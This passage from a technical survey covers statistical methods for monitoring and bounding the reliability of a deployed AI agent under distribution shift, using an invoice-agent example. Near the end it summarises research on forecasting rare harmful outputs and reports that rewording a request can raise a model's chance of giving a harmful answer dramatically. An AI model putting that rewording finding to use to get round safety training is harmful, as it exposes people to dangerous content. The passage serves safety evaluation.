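An alarm for new steps can't detect steps that have disappeared. For example, an agent that never asks a colleague for advice leaves out a step without adding a new pair of steps. In *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams*, Lu, Chen and Poon (2021) treat each new behaviour as a possible point of change, check whether the change is significant, and search the log in both directions to find removed behaviour as well.

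### Why unlabelled data can't reveal accuracy

The 33 extra new steps per 1,000 might all be harmless or all be mistakes. If the agent would otherwise have been right on 96% of those decisions, reliability falls by between 0 and about 3.2 percentage points.

A harmless change can easily cause an alarm. If a software update renames "clear invoice" to "clear payment", every pair that includes the activity counts as new, even though the agent does the same work as well as before.

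A harmful change may not trigger any alarm. Suppose a new law requires a tax certificate for 8% of invoices, and the agent keeps paying them without one. The invoices and the agent's steps look the same as before. But if the agent used to get 96% of these invoices right and now gets all of them wrong, its overall accuracy falls by 7.7 percentage points.

Without labels (judgments of whether each decision was right), no monitor can reliably detect a new law that changes which decisions are right but leaves the invoices and the agent's behaviour unchanged. If two companies have identical invoices and identical agents, but the law applies to only one company, the monitor receives the same data at both and is equally likely to raise an alarm at either.

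To infer accuracy without labels, the analyst must make an assumption that rules out one of the two companies. The correction to 88.8% assumed that accuracy had not changed on either covered or blind decisions, which is reasonable after a change in the mix of cases but wrong after a change in the rules. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call such assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic.

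They also show that the size of a visible change is a poor guide to the harm it does. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on several kinds of altered image. Shifting the digits reduced accuracy the most, even though it looks harmless to a person compared with blurring them or drawing zigzags over them.

### How many decisions to check

Labels avoid these assumptions, but somebody has to provide them. Suppose experienced clerks check randomly chosen decisions, and the company wants to know whether reliability has fallen from 93.8% to 88.8%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the drop, it needs

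n ≈ [1.645 × √(0.938 × 0.062) + 1.28 × √(0.888 × 0.112)]² / 0.05² ≈ 257 decisions.

The two multipliers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. The company would raise an alarm at 23 or more errors. It would expect about 16 if nothing had changed and about 29 after the drop. At three minutes per decision, the check takes about 13 hours.

This treats the 93.8% as known exactly. If it comes from a sample of similar size, the company needs about 540 decisions in each sample. Smaller drops take many more decisions to detect, and a drop of one point would take about 5,300.

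### Checking continuously

A company that repeats this test every week with a fresh sample has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²), because each test has a 5% chance of one. Adding each week's decisions to one growing sample doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an ordinary test with a 10% error rate and found that its false alarm rate soon exceeded 10% when they recalculated it each time new data arrived.

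They propose a sequential test, which stays valid however often anyone looks at it:

1. From labelled cases before deployment, calculate an upper bound on the agent's normal error rate.
2. After each new labelled decision, calculate a lower bound on its current error rate, using a formula that holds at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance, such as two percentage points.

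The tolerance lets the company ignore harmless changes, but it has to be smaller than the drop the company wants to catch. In one simulation, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate and the tolerance was 5 points. With those settings, the invoice agent's fall to 88.8% shouldn't cause an alarm.

#### A test that works like a bet

Many sequential tests work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A gambler starts with €1. For the invoice agent, each error multiplies the money by 0.112/0.062 = 1.81, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.888/0.938 = 0.947. If the error rate is still 6.2%, the bets are fair, and the gambler's money is what mathematicians call a martingale, meaning that it isn't expected to grow or shrink. In that case, by Ville's inequality (1939), an alarm set at €20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, even if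 the company checks after every decision for years.

If the error rate is 11.2% from the start, the alarm comes after about 180 labelled decisions on average, fewer than the 257 the fixed test uses. The number needed for an alarm varies widely by chance, and about one time in ten it exceeds 380.

The bet is slow to detect a late change, because the gambler steadily loses money while the agent is doing well. If the change comes after 1,000 decisions at the old error rate, the gambler typically has less than a millionth of a euro left, and the alarm takes about 1,000 more decisions. If it comes after 10,000, the alarm takes about 8,500 more.

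*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the starting money among many gamblers who begin at different times. The gambler who begins just after the change has not yet lost anything. If 1,000 gamblers shared the euro equally in the invoice example, this gambler would have to turn a thousandth of a euro into €20, which takes about 560 decisions. With 10,000 gamblers, it takes about 690. The delay now grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and the paper proves that this growth is unavoidable for any method with the same lasting protection against false alarms.

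The paper itself applies the idea to unlabelled inputs. The method gives each new input a score, such as a classifier's uncertainty, ranks the score against a fixed set of earlier ones and bets that the ranks have shifted. In experiments on artificial data and altered photographs, it was two to five times faster than earlier methods at detecting changes that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs. Like any monitor without labels, it detects changes in the inputs whether or not they do harm.

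Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can also be slow to detect a change after a long good period. If the work keeps changing, the applicable version of the test tracks the average error rate since deployment, which moves slowly once many decisions have accumulated. After 10,000 decisions at 6.2%, it would take about 6,700 at 11.2% to raise the average by two points. The company can start a new test every month, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test at every decision, but the guarantee then covers only the average time between false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, that average could be as little as 20 decisions, so each test would need a far stricter limit on that chance.

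#### Using a model to judge more decisions

A language model can judge far more decisions than clerks can, and the clerks' labels can correct the model's estimate of the error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction much as a doubly robust estimator does, but without weights. Suppose the model marks 4% of all decisions as errors. If it marks 5% in a random sample where clerks find 11%, the corrected estimate is 4% + (11% − 5%) = 10%.

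One experiment tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 model-made labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, while a test that used only the true labels did so at about step 530. After the limit was crossed, the combined method therefore needed about 220 true labels instead of 250, a useful but modest saving. Better judges helped more, and with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at about step 450. The experiments accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a company that wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer with either method.

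### Late labels and missing labels

These calculations assume that labels arrive promptly and cover a random sample. If the agent makes 200 decisions a day and clerks check 20 of them, they will have checked 257 in 13 days. If the company instead waits for suppliers to dispute wrong payments, which may take 60 days, the agent makes 12,000 more decisions before the first full set of outcomes arrives. With accuracy at 88.8% instead of 93.8%, those decisions include 600 extra errors.

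Late labels can also bias the estimate. A dispute shows at once that a payment was wrong, but a payment counts as right only after 60 days without one. If the analyst includes only decisions with known outcomes, every payment counted from the last 60 days will be an error. If the analyst instead counts all undisputed payments as right, recent accuracy will look too high. The analyst can avoid both errors by evaluating only decisions that are at least 60 days old and using the clerks' checks for more recent ones.

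Many companies have labels only for the cases that somebody reviewed, and these are rarely typical. Suppose clerks review the 10% of decisions that the agent flags as uncertain, and find that 70% of them are correct. Accuracy on the other 90% then drops from 96.4% to 90.9%, while accuracy on the reviewed cases stays at 70%. Overall reliability falls from 93.8% to 88.8%, but the clerks can't detect this from the cases they review.

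The company therefore has to check some of the decisions that nobody would normally review. For example, out of 1,000 decisions, clerks could check all 100 flagged ones and a random 45 of the other 900. Each randomly checked decision then represents 20 unflagged ones. If the clerks find 30 errors among the flagged decisions and 4 in the random sample, the estimated total is 30 + (4 × 20) = 110 errors, or 89% reliability. Chance could easily make this total 40 too high or too low, because the total depends heavily on the 4 errors in the sample. More random checks would therefore improve the estimate more than studying the flagged decisions more closely.

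### How much accuracy changes in practice

The best measurements of lost accuracy come from models that predict how a case will end. *How do I update my model?* (2021) trained models on the earliest part of each of five logs, tested them on the latest 20% of cases, and compared them with models also trained on the data in between. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

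In the most extreme case, a log of German farm subsidy applications where the process had changed, the old model scored 0.53 and the updated ones at least 0.99. For five of the twelve outcomes that the paper predicted, full retraining improved the score by less than 10%, and the median gain was about 11%. Part of the gain came from having up to eight times as much training data, rather than from newer data. When the old model was trained on half of the available data instead of an eighth, the median gain was still about 10%, and the old subsidy model was still close to guessing.

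Updating can make a system worse. On an artificial loan log, retraining with the old settings lowered one score from 0.81 to 0.70. A company that updates its agent's instructions or escalation thresholds should test the new version before switching, even if the old one is clearly out of date.

There is much less evidence for language-model agents. *Recursive Governance* (2026) tested a drift monitor on 17 simulated agents. The monitor flagged all seven agents whose behaviour the researchers had altered and none of the other ten. The altered agents scored at least 3.3 times the alarm threshold, so the changes were large and easy to detect. With only ten unaltered agents, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. When the researchers set the threshold differently, the monitor also flagged some of the unaltered agents.

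*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) monitored agents in production for 15 days. In one episode, an agent's score fell to 64.9 and stayed between 63 and 67 for three hours. But the score is the framework's own composite measure, so the drop doesn't show how many more tasks went wrong.

*Agent Drift* (2026) reports that tests with fewer than 50 turns catch only 25% of the cases in which an agent's behaviour eventually drifts. The figure depends on how the paper defines drift, and a change in behaviour needn't be a mistake. The finding is still a good reason to monitor long-running agents separately from those that start afresh with each case.

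*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes an alarm for production agents that compares each prompt with examples of wanted and unwanted work. Its thresholds come from 100 synthetic prompts. Users mark each alert as right or wrong, and the alarm updates its examples from their answers. This can reduce false alarms, but it can't show how many problems the alarm misses, because users only judge the alerts. A company could estimate that number by having clerks check a random sample of the work that caused no alert, or by running the alarm on old records from a period when it knows something went wrong.

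## Bounding reliability where data are missing

A company can calculate lower and upper bounds on its agent's reliability even if it knows nothing about how well the agent handles blind decisions. The invoice agent makes 80% of its decisions in covered pairs, where it is right 96% of the time, and 20% in blind ones. If it got every blind decision wrong, its reliability would be 0.80 × 96% = 76.8%. If it got them all right, its reliability would be 76.8% + 20% = 96.8%.

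Statisticians call such a range a Manski bound, after the economist Charles Manski. Its width equals the blind mass, so a longer log narrows the range only if it covers more of the agent's decisions. If the agent's blind mass were 6%, as estimated from the log, the range would run from 90.2% to 96.2%. Counting blind decisions in a short supervised trial can show whether the true figure is closer to 6% or 20%.

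Even a range of 20 points can settle some questions. A company can go ahead if it needs 75% reliability, but not if it needs 97%. If it needs 90%, the agent has to be right on at least 66% of its blind decisions, and experienced clerks can judge a sample of them to see whether that is plausible. Narrowing the range without new data requires an assumption.

### Assuming that similar cases turn out alike

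*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* assumes that a step's success rate changes only gradually from one case to a similar one. The analyst chooses a way to measure the distance between cases and a number L, the most that the success rate can change per unit of distance. Each covered case then limits how badly the same step can do in an uncovered case:

lowest possible success rate = success rate in the covered case − L × distance.

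The analyst calculates this for every covered case and keeps the highest result as the lower limit. For the upper limit, the analyst adds instead of subtracting and keeps the lowest result. Khan, Saveski and Ugander prove that, with enough data, these limits converge to the tightest ones the assumption allows.

Suppose clerks pay invoices of up to €10,000 and pass larger ones to a manager, but the agent pays the larger ones too. Its blind decisions are all payments above €10,000, half of them for €13,000 and half for €18,000. Payments of €10,000, the largest covered amount, succeed 90% of the time. If the success rate can fall by at most 6 points per €1,000, it is at least 72% for the €13,000 invoices and 42% for the €18,000 ones, or 57% on average. Overall reliability is then at least 76.8% + 0.2 × 57% = 88.2%.

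| Largest change in success rate per €1,000 | Lowest accuracy on blind decisions | Lowest overall reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 73.5% | 91.5% |
| 5 points | 62.5% | 89.3% |
| 6 points | 57% | 88.2% |
| 10 points | 35% | 83.8% |
| No limit | 0% | 76.8% |

The agent's actual reliability was 88.8%, so an analyst who assumed a limit L of 5 points would have reported a minimum that was too high. An analyst can tell from the log that L is too small if the success rate changes faster than L among covered cases, but can't confirm from the log that L is large enough. For example, a law that requires a second signature above €15,000 could make the success rate drop suddenly at that amount, where the log has no payments.

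Khan, Saveski and Ugander therefore suggest working out which values of L would justify the decision and then asking whether those values are plausible, rather than fixing L in advance. A company that needs 88% reliability can deploy the agent if the success rate falls by no more than about 6.2 points per €1,000. People who know the work can discuss this rate of decline more easily than an abstract error rate.

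The upper limit in this example stays at 96.8% for any L of 4 points or more, since a 90% success rate could rise to 100% within €3,000. The limit falls to 94.8% if we assume that larger invoices are never easier than smaller ones, because then no blind payment can succeed more than 90% of the time.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander tested the smoothness assumption on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, for which Yahoo had chosen the featured articles at random. They kept only the data that a more selective policy would have produced, and used them to estimate the click rates of less selective policies. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the visits lacked support. Assuming smoothness with L = 1 made the ranges 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. A model that extrapolated from the supported visits overestimated the click rates.

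A second test, on yeast data, shows what happens if L is too small. With 10,000 examples, the ranges contained the true value in 96.9% of runs for L = 3 but only 9.5% for L = 2. Most of the failures for L = 2 were easy to notice, because the estimated success rates already changed faster than the assumption allowed, so the method couldn't produce a range. With 1,000 examples, the method always produced a range, so a small log may not reveal that L is too small.

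Smoothness also can't help with overrides, because there is no covered override from which to measure a distance. Their range remains 0% to 100%.

### Limiting how much the mix can change

All these ranges depend on accuracy on covered decisions staying at 96%. But 96% is an average, and the agent may be better at some covered pairs than others. If the harder pairs become more common, accuracy on covered decisions will fall even though the agent is as accurate on each pair as before.

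Suppose no covered pair becomes more than G times as common in the agent's work as it was in the log. Failures in that pair then also become at most G times as common. Adding up the covered pairs, and assuming that every uncovered decision fails, gives

future failure rate ≤ G × logged failure rate + uncovered mass.

If 1% of logged decisions failed, G is 3, and 5% of the agent's decisions are uncovered, the future failure rate is at most 3 × 1% + 5% = 8%. The bound is exact if the agent always fails in pairs that made up 1% of the log and those pairs become three times as common.

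For the invoice agent, errors in covered pairs make up 3.76% of the logged decisions (376 of 10,000). With G = 3 and 20% of decisions blind, the failure rate is at most 3 × 3.76% + 20% = 31.3%, so reliability is at least 68.7%. This lower bound is 8 points below the Manski minimum because it also allows for a change in the mix of covered decisions.

G is a cap on the importance weights from off-policy evaluation, so the analyst only needs to know how large the largest weight could be. That is still hard to know for pairs with 50 examples, but easier for broad classes of work. If foreign invoices made up 4% of last year's total and never more than 10% in any month, G = 2.5 is a reasonable starting point for that class, and monitoring can raise an alarm if the share goes above 10%. The bound also requires the mix within the class to stay the same, because foreign invoices from a new country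 could be much harder than the old ones.

Distributionally robust evaluation extends this idea. The analyst defines a set of possible future mixes and reports the highest failure rate over all of them. If the set contains every mix in which no pair becomes more than G times as common, this rate is the average failure rate over the worst 1/G of the logged decisions. With a failure rate of 1% and G = 3, the worst third of the log contains all the failures, so its failure rate is 3%, as in the formula above.

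The set can also include situations missing from the log, as long as they are close to logged ones. If changing the invoice amounts by an average of €500 would turn the old mix into the new one, and the success rate changes by at most 6 points per €1,000, the failure rate can rise by at most 3 points. The analyst has to defend both the limit on the mix and the smoothness assumption, because this bound depends on both.

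### Conformal prediction

These bounds describe an average over many decisions, but an agent in the middle of a case needs to know whether it can trust its next step. Conformal prediction gives it a set of possible steps that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The ordinary method works as follows:

1. Take 99 past decisions for which experienced clerks have determined the right step.
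2. Score each decision by how unlikely the agent thought the right step was.
3. Find the 90th lowest score.
4. For a new decision, include every step whose score is no higher than that.

If the new decision comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct step is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, whatever model the agent runs on.

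Under distribution shift, the new decision's score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking with the past scores. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each decision, past or new, by how many times as common its situation is in the new work as in the old. The threshold becomes the lowest score for which the past decisions scoring at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, including the new decision's.

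Suppose each of the 99 past decisions has a weight of 1. If the new decision's weight is 5, the total is 104 and the threshold moves up from the 90th lowest score to the 94th. If its weight is 20, the 99 past decisions make up only 83% of the total. No past score can serve as the 90% threshold, so the set has to include every possible step, and the agent should hand the decision to a person.

That result is sensible for a situation the log barely covers, but it depends on correct weights. A situation that could never have occurred in the old work has an infinite weight. If an analyst estimates the weights, for example with a classifier that tells new cases from old ones, the estimate will be finite, and the method may then return a single confident answer without a valid guarantee. The guarantee therefore requires overlap, meaning that the old work must have had some chance of producing every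 situation in the new work.

Smaller errors in the weights also weaken the guarantee. If foreign invoices rise from 10% to 30% of the work but the analyst's weights imply 20%, the weights put 10% of the decisions in the wrong group, and the guaranteed probability falls from 90% to 80%. A change in the rules is more serious, because the method assumes that the right step in a given situation has not changed.

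If a company lets the agent act whenever a set contains only one step, those actions may be right less than 90% of the time. For example, half the sets might include every possible step and so always contain the right one. The other half, with one step each, would then need to be right only 80% of the time for the average to reach 90%.

### Three hundred trials without a failure

Fresh trials can replace many of these assumptions. If an agent fails independently with probability q on each of N trials, the chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − q)^N. The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%:

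q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. The company doesn't need a log or a measure of similarity between cases to calculate this bound. If the trials are a random sample of the agent's future work, they include blind decisions in the right proportion. A trial can also be a whole case, so the result can include the consequences of the agent's own mistakes.

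However, a good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the company would need 473 trials in total with only one failure to bring it back to 1%.

It is better to plan for some failures from the start. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which is about testing AI systems, gives a formula for the number of random tests needed to estimate a failure rate with a given precision. By this formula, it takes roughly 770 tests to show that a failure rate is below 1% when it is probably about 0.5%. Whichever plan the company chooses, it can't restart after each failure and report only the clean run. If it changes the agent after a failure, the count has to start again from zero.

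The trials also have to be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses a model in which one failure makes another more likely. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on the trial after a failure. Failures then come in long runs separated by long successful periods, and the agent has a 73% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. With this much dependence, 300 clean trials would show only that the failure rate is below about 9%. A company can reduce this dependence by spreading its trials over different suppliers and weeks, and by starting the agent afresh each time.

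Finally, someone has to notice the failures. This is fairly easy when testing a nuclear reactor's protection system, because it should shut the reactor down in every simulated emergency. An invoice agent can fail by paying a bad invoice or by blocking a good one, and a clerk may miss either. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives cautious bounds for a related problem in self-driving cars, where the assessor may not know which types of failure have occurred.

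### When the trials have the wrong mix

Software engineers faced the problem of unrepresentative tests long before language models. They describe a system's use with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of request the system gets and the probability of each. The same software can be more reliable for one user than for another if their profiles differ, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies this point to language models.

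Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what failure-free tests are worth if the profile in use differs from the one in the tests. Suppose the system passes n₁ tests of the first kind, n₂ of the second and so on, without a failure. If pᵢ is the share of kind i in actual use, then at 95% confidence

failure rate in use ≤ 3.0 × (largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ).

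To prove the bound, let qᵢ be the unknown failure rate for kind i. The chance of seeing no failures is at most e to the power of −(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + ...). The 95% bound covers only failure rates for which this chance is at least 5%, so n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + ... can't exceed ln(20), or about 3.0. The failure rate in use is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + ..., and each term equals nᵢqᵢ multiplied by pᵢ/nᵢ, so the total is at most 3.0 times the largest pᵢ/nᵢ.

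When the two profiles match, every pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N and the bound is 3/N. If the kind of request whose share has grown by the largest factor is S times as common in use as in the tests, the bound is 3S/N. S corresponds to G in the reweighting bound. If the company didn't test some kind of request, it must assume that every such request fails and add that kind's whole share to the bound, as it does with uncovered mass.

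Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests of five kinds:

| Kind of request | Failure-free tests | Share of tests | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

If the profiles match, the bound is 0.1%. With the profile in the last column, kind 3 is 51 times as common as in the tests, and the formula gives a bound of 5.1%, while an exact calculation gives 4.0%. So 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 4%, because only six of them cover kind 3, which now makes up a tenth of the work.

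A few well-chosen tests solve most of the problem. With 300 more failure-free tests of kind 3, the bound stays below 0.23% even if the share of any one kind rises by 10 points. With 300 more of every kind, it stays at 0.1%. A company that expects its work to change should therefore test rare kinds of case more than their current share would justify. To estimate average reliability, it can then reweight the results to the expected profile, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes for existing tests.

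#### An estimate instead of a worst case

In *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) object that worst-case bounds require longer and more expensive testing than accurate estimates would. They treat both the operational profile and the failure rates as uncertain, start with a probability distribution for each, and update the distributions as data arrive.

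Suppose an invoice agent passes 300 trials, 285 with domestic invoices and 15 with foreign ones. In its first month of work, 80 of 400 invoices are foreign. If the analyst initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, the expected failure rate after the trials is 1 in 287 for domestic invoices and 1 in 17 for foreign ones. Weighting these rates by the first month's mix of invoices gives an expected failure rate of about 1.5%. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives an upper bound of 4.0% for the same data.

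The estimate of 1.5% is less pessimistic, but with only 15 foreign trials, a different starting distribution could easily halve or double it. The full method also gives the probability that the failure rate exceeds a chosen limit, which is more useful for a decision than the average alone.

Both methods assume that the mix of cases within each kind of request doesn't change. That is a strong assumption for an agent that reads free text, since a single kind of request, such as "foreign invoice", covers many situations.

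Findings differ on how much an incorrect profile matters. Pietrantuono and colleagues report that, in one early study, the error in estimated reliability was less than a fifth of the error in the profile in 99.4% of the set-ups examined. Another study found that the error grew in proportion to the error in the profile. Both results are possible because the profile matters only if some kinds of request fail more often than others. If an agent fails on 1% of requests of every kind, its overall failure rate is 1% whatever the profile.

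### Adding human review to reach a target

When the agent alone isn't reliable enough, a company can test the agent and its reviewers as one system. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a procedure for this in *READY or Not* and try it on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system reads a patient's records and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states how confident it is. The gate accepts an answer if the stated confidence is high enough and otherwise sends it to a clinician, whereas Pal and Bhattacharya's gate for the purchasing log counts earlier examples.

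If the gate accepts a share c of the answers, then

reliability = c × accuracy of accepted answers + (1 − c) × accuracy of human review.

Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the cases in half. On one half, they chose the confidence threshold that required the least human review while still reaching 81% reliability, the 76% target plus a safety margin. They then tested this threshold unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

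| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| 95% lower bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Accuracy alone would give a company no reason to prefer either system, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the gate had picked cases for review at random, both systems would have needed review for nearly half their cases to reach 81%.

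Both systems were well above the 76% target, so the table overstates the minimum review needed to reach it. The safety margin explains part of the excess, but it was useful. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds qualified with it and only 46% without it. Another cause is that some systems use few distinct confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and every case had to go to a clinician to reach the target.

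No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a system would still qualify. At 75% accuracy, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 wouldn't.

READY assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases, and this is the assumption that matters most for a company whose work is changing. A random split does not test how the gate performs on a different mix of cases. Suppose 5% of future audits were of a kind missing from the 750, and the system got all of them wrong without escalating any. The lower bounds would fall to 78.5% for Sonnet 5 and 75.7% for GPT-5.4, which would then miss the target. Chatrath and colleagues say that a company should rerun the agent and repeat the whole procedure after a material change in the population,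 the agent or its tools.

### Failures too rare to see in a test

Random trials are impractical for rare failures, such as one triggered by an odd phrase in 1 of every 100,000 invoices. Replaying old work is more practical, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's replay method loses resolution as events become rarer. A fault that occurs once in a million replies has only an 18% chance of appearing in a replay of 200,000.

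*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from failures that almost happened. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. The method estimates the probability of an answer for each of, say, 1,000 test requests, takes the ten highest, and fits a trend to them to predict the highest probability among 100,000 requests.

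As a rough illustration of the trend, suppose the riskiest request in 100 causes a failure with probability 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, the probability is 10⁻²·²⁵ for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁷, or 2%, for the riskiest in 100,000. A failure that never appeared in the test could therefore be much more likely on at least one request in actual use than it was on any request in the test.

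Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

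The errors could also be very large. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. These figures are for the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

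Estimating such small probabilities takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed by altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. They then use importance weights to estimate, from the altered model's answers, how often the original would misbehave. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

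Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. A company that tests each situation in only one form could therefore miss a serious weakness.

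They then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the highest probability among the other 70%. Their plot shows a close match, though they report no average error. But they split the requests at random, so the 30% contained seven or eight versions of a typical request and the 70% contained the rest. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new kinds of request.

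Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test requests and real ones come from the same source, and say they did not study distribution shift. Their longest extrapolations cover a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. For an invoice agent, the same method could estimate how often a familiar kind of invoice will cause a rare disaster, but it could not be used to anticipate problems with a kind of invoice that first appears next year.

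### Choosing a method

| Method | What it assumes | What data it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski bound | Accuracy on covered decisions stays the same | Covered accuracy and the agent's blind mass | The range is too wide to help, or the covered mix changes |
| Smoothness bound | The same step has similar success in similar cases | Outcomes of that step in nearby cases | Success changes suddenly where there are no data, or nobody ever took the step |
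| Limited reweighting | No covered pair becomes more than G times as common | Logged failure rate, uncovered mass and a defensible G | G is too small, or the right step changes |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Old work overlaps with new, and the right step stays the same | Decisions with known right steps, and accurate weights | New situations have no precedent, or the weights are wrong |
| Failure-free trials | Trials are independent and represent future work | About 300 clean trials for a 1% bound | Failures cluster, judges miss them, or the work changes |
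| Bishop and Povyakalo's bound | Only the shares of known kinds of request change | Failure-free tests of each kind, and the new shares | The mix within a kind changes |
| Pietrantuono and colleagues' estimate | The same, plus a starting distribution for each unknown | Test results by kind, and observed use | Data are few and the starting distribution is poor |
| READY | Future cases come from the same population as the test cases | Separate cases for choosing and testing the gate, and reviewer accuracy | The population changes, or reviewers do worse than assumed |
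| Rare-failure extrapolation | Requests come from the same source, and the trend continues | Estimated failure probabilities for many requests | New kinds of request appear, or the trend breaks |
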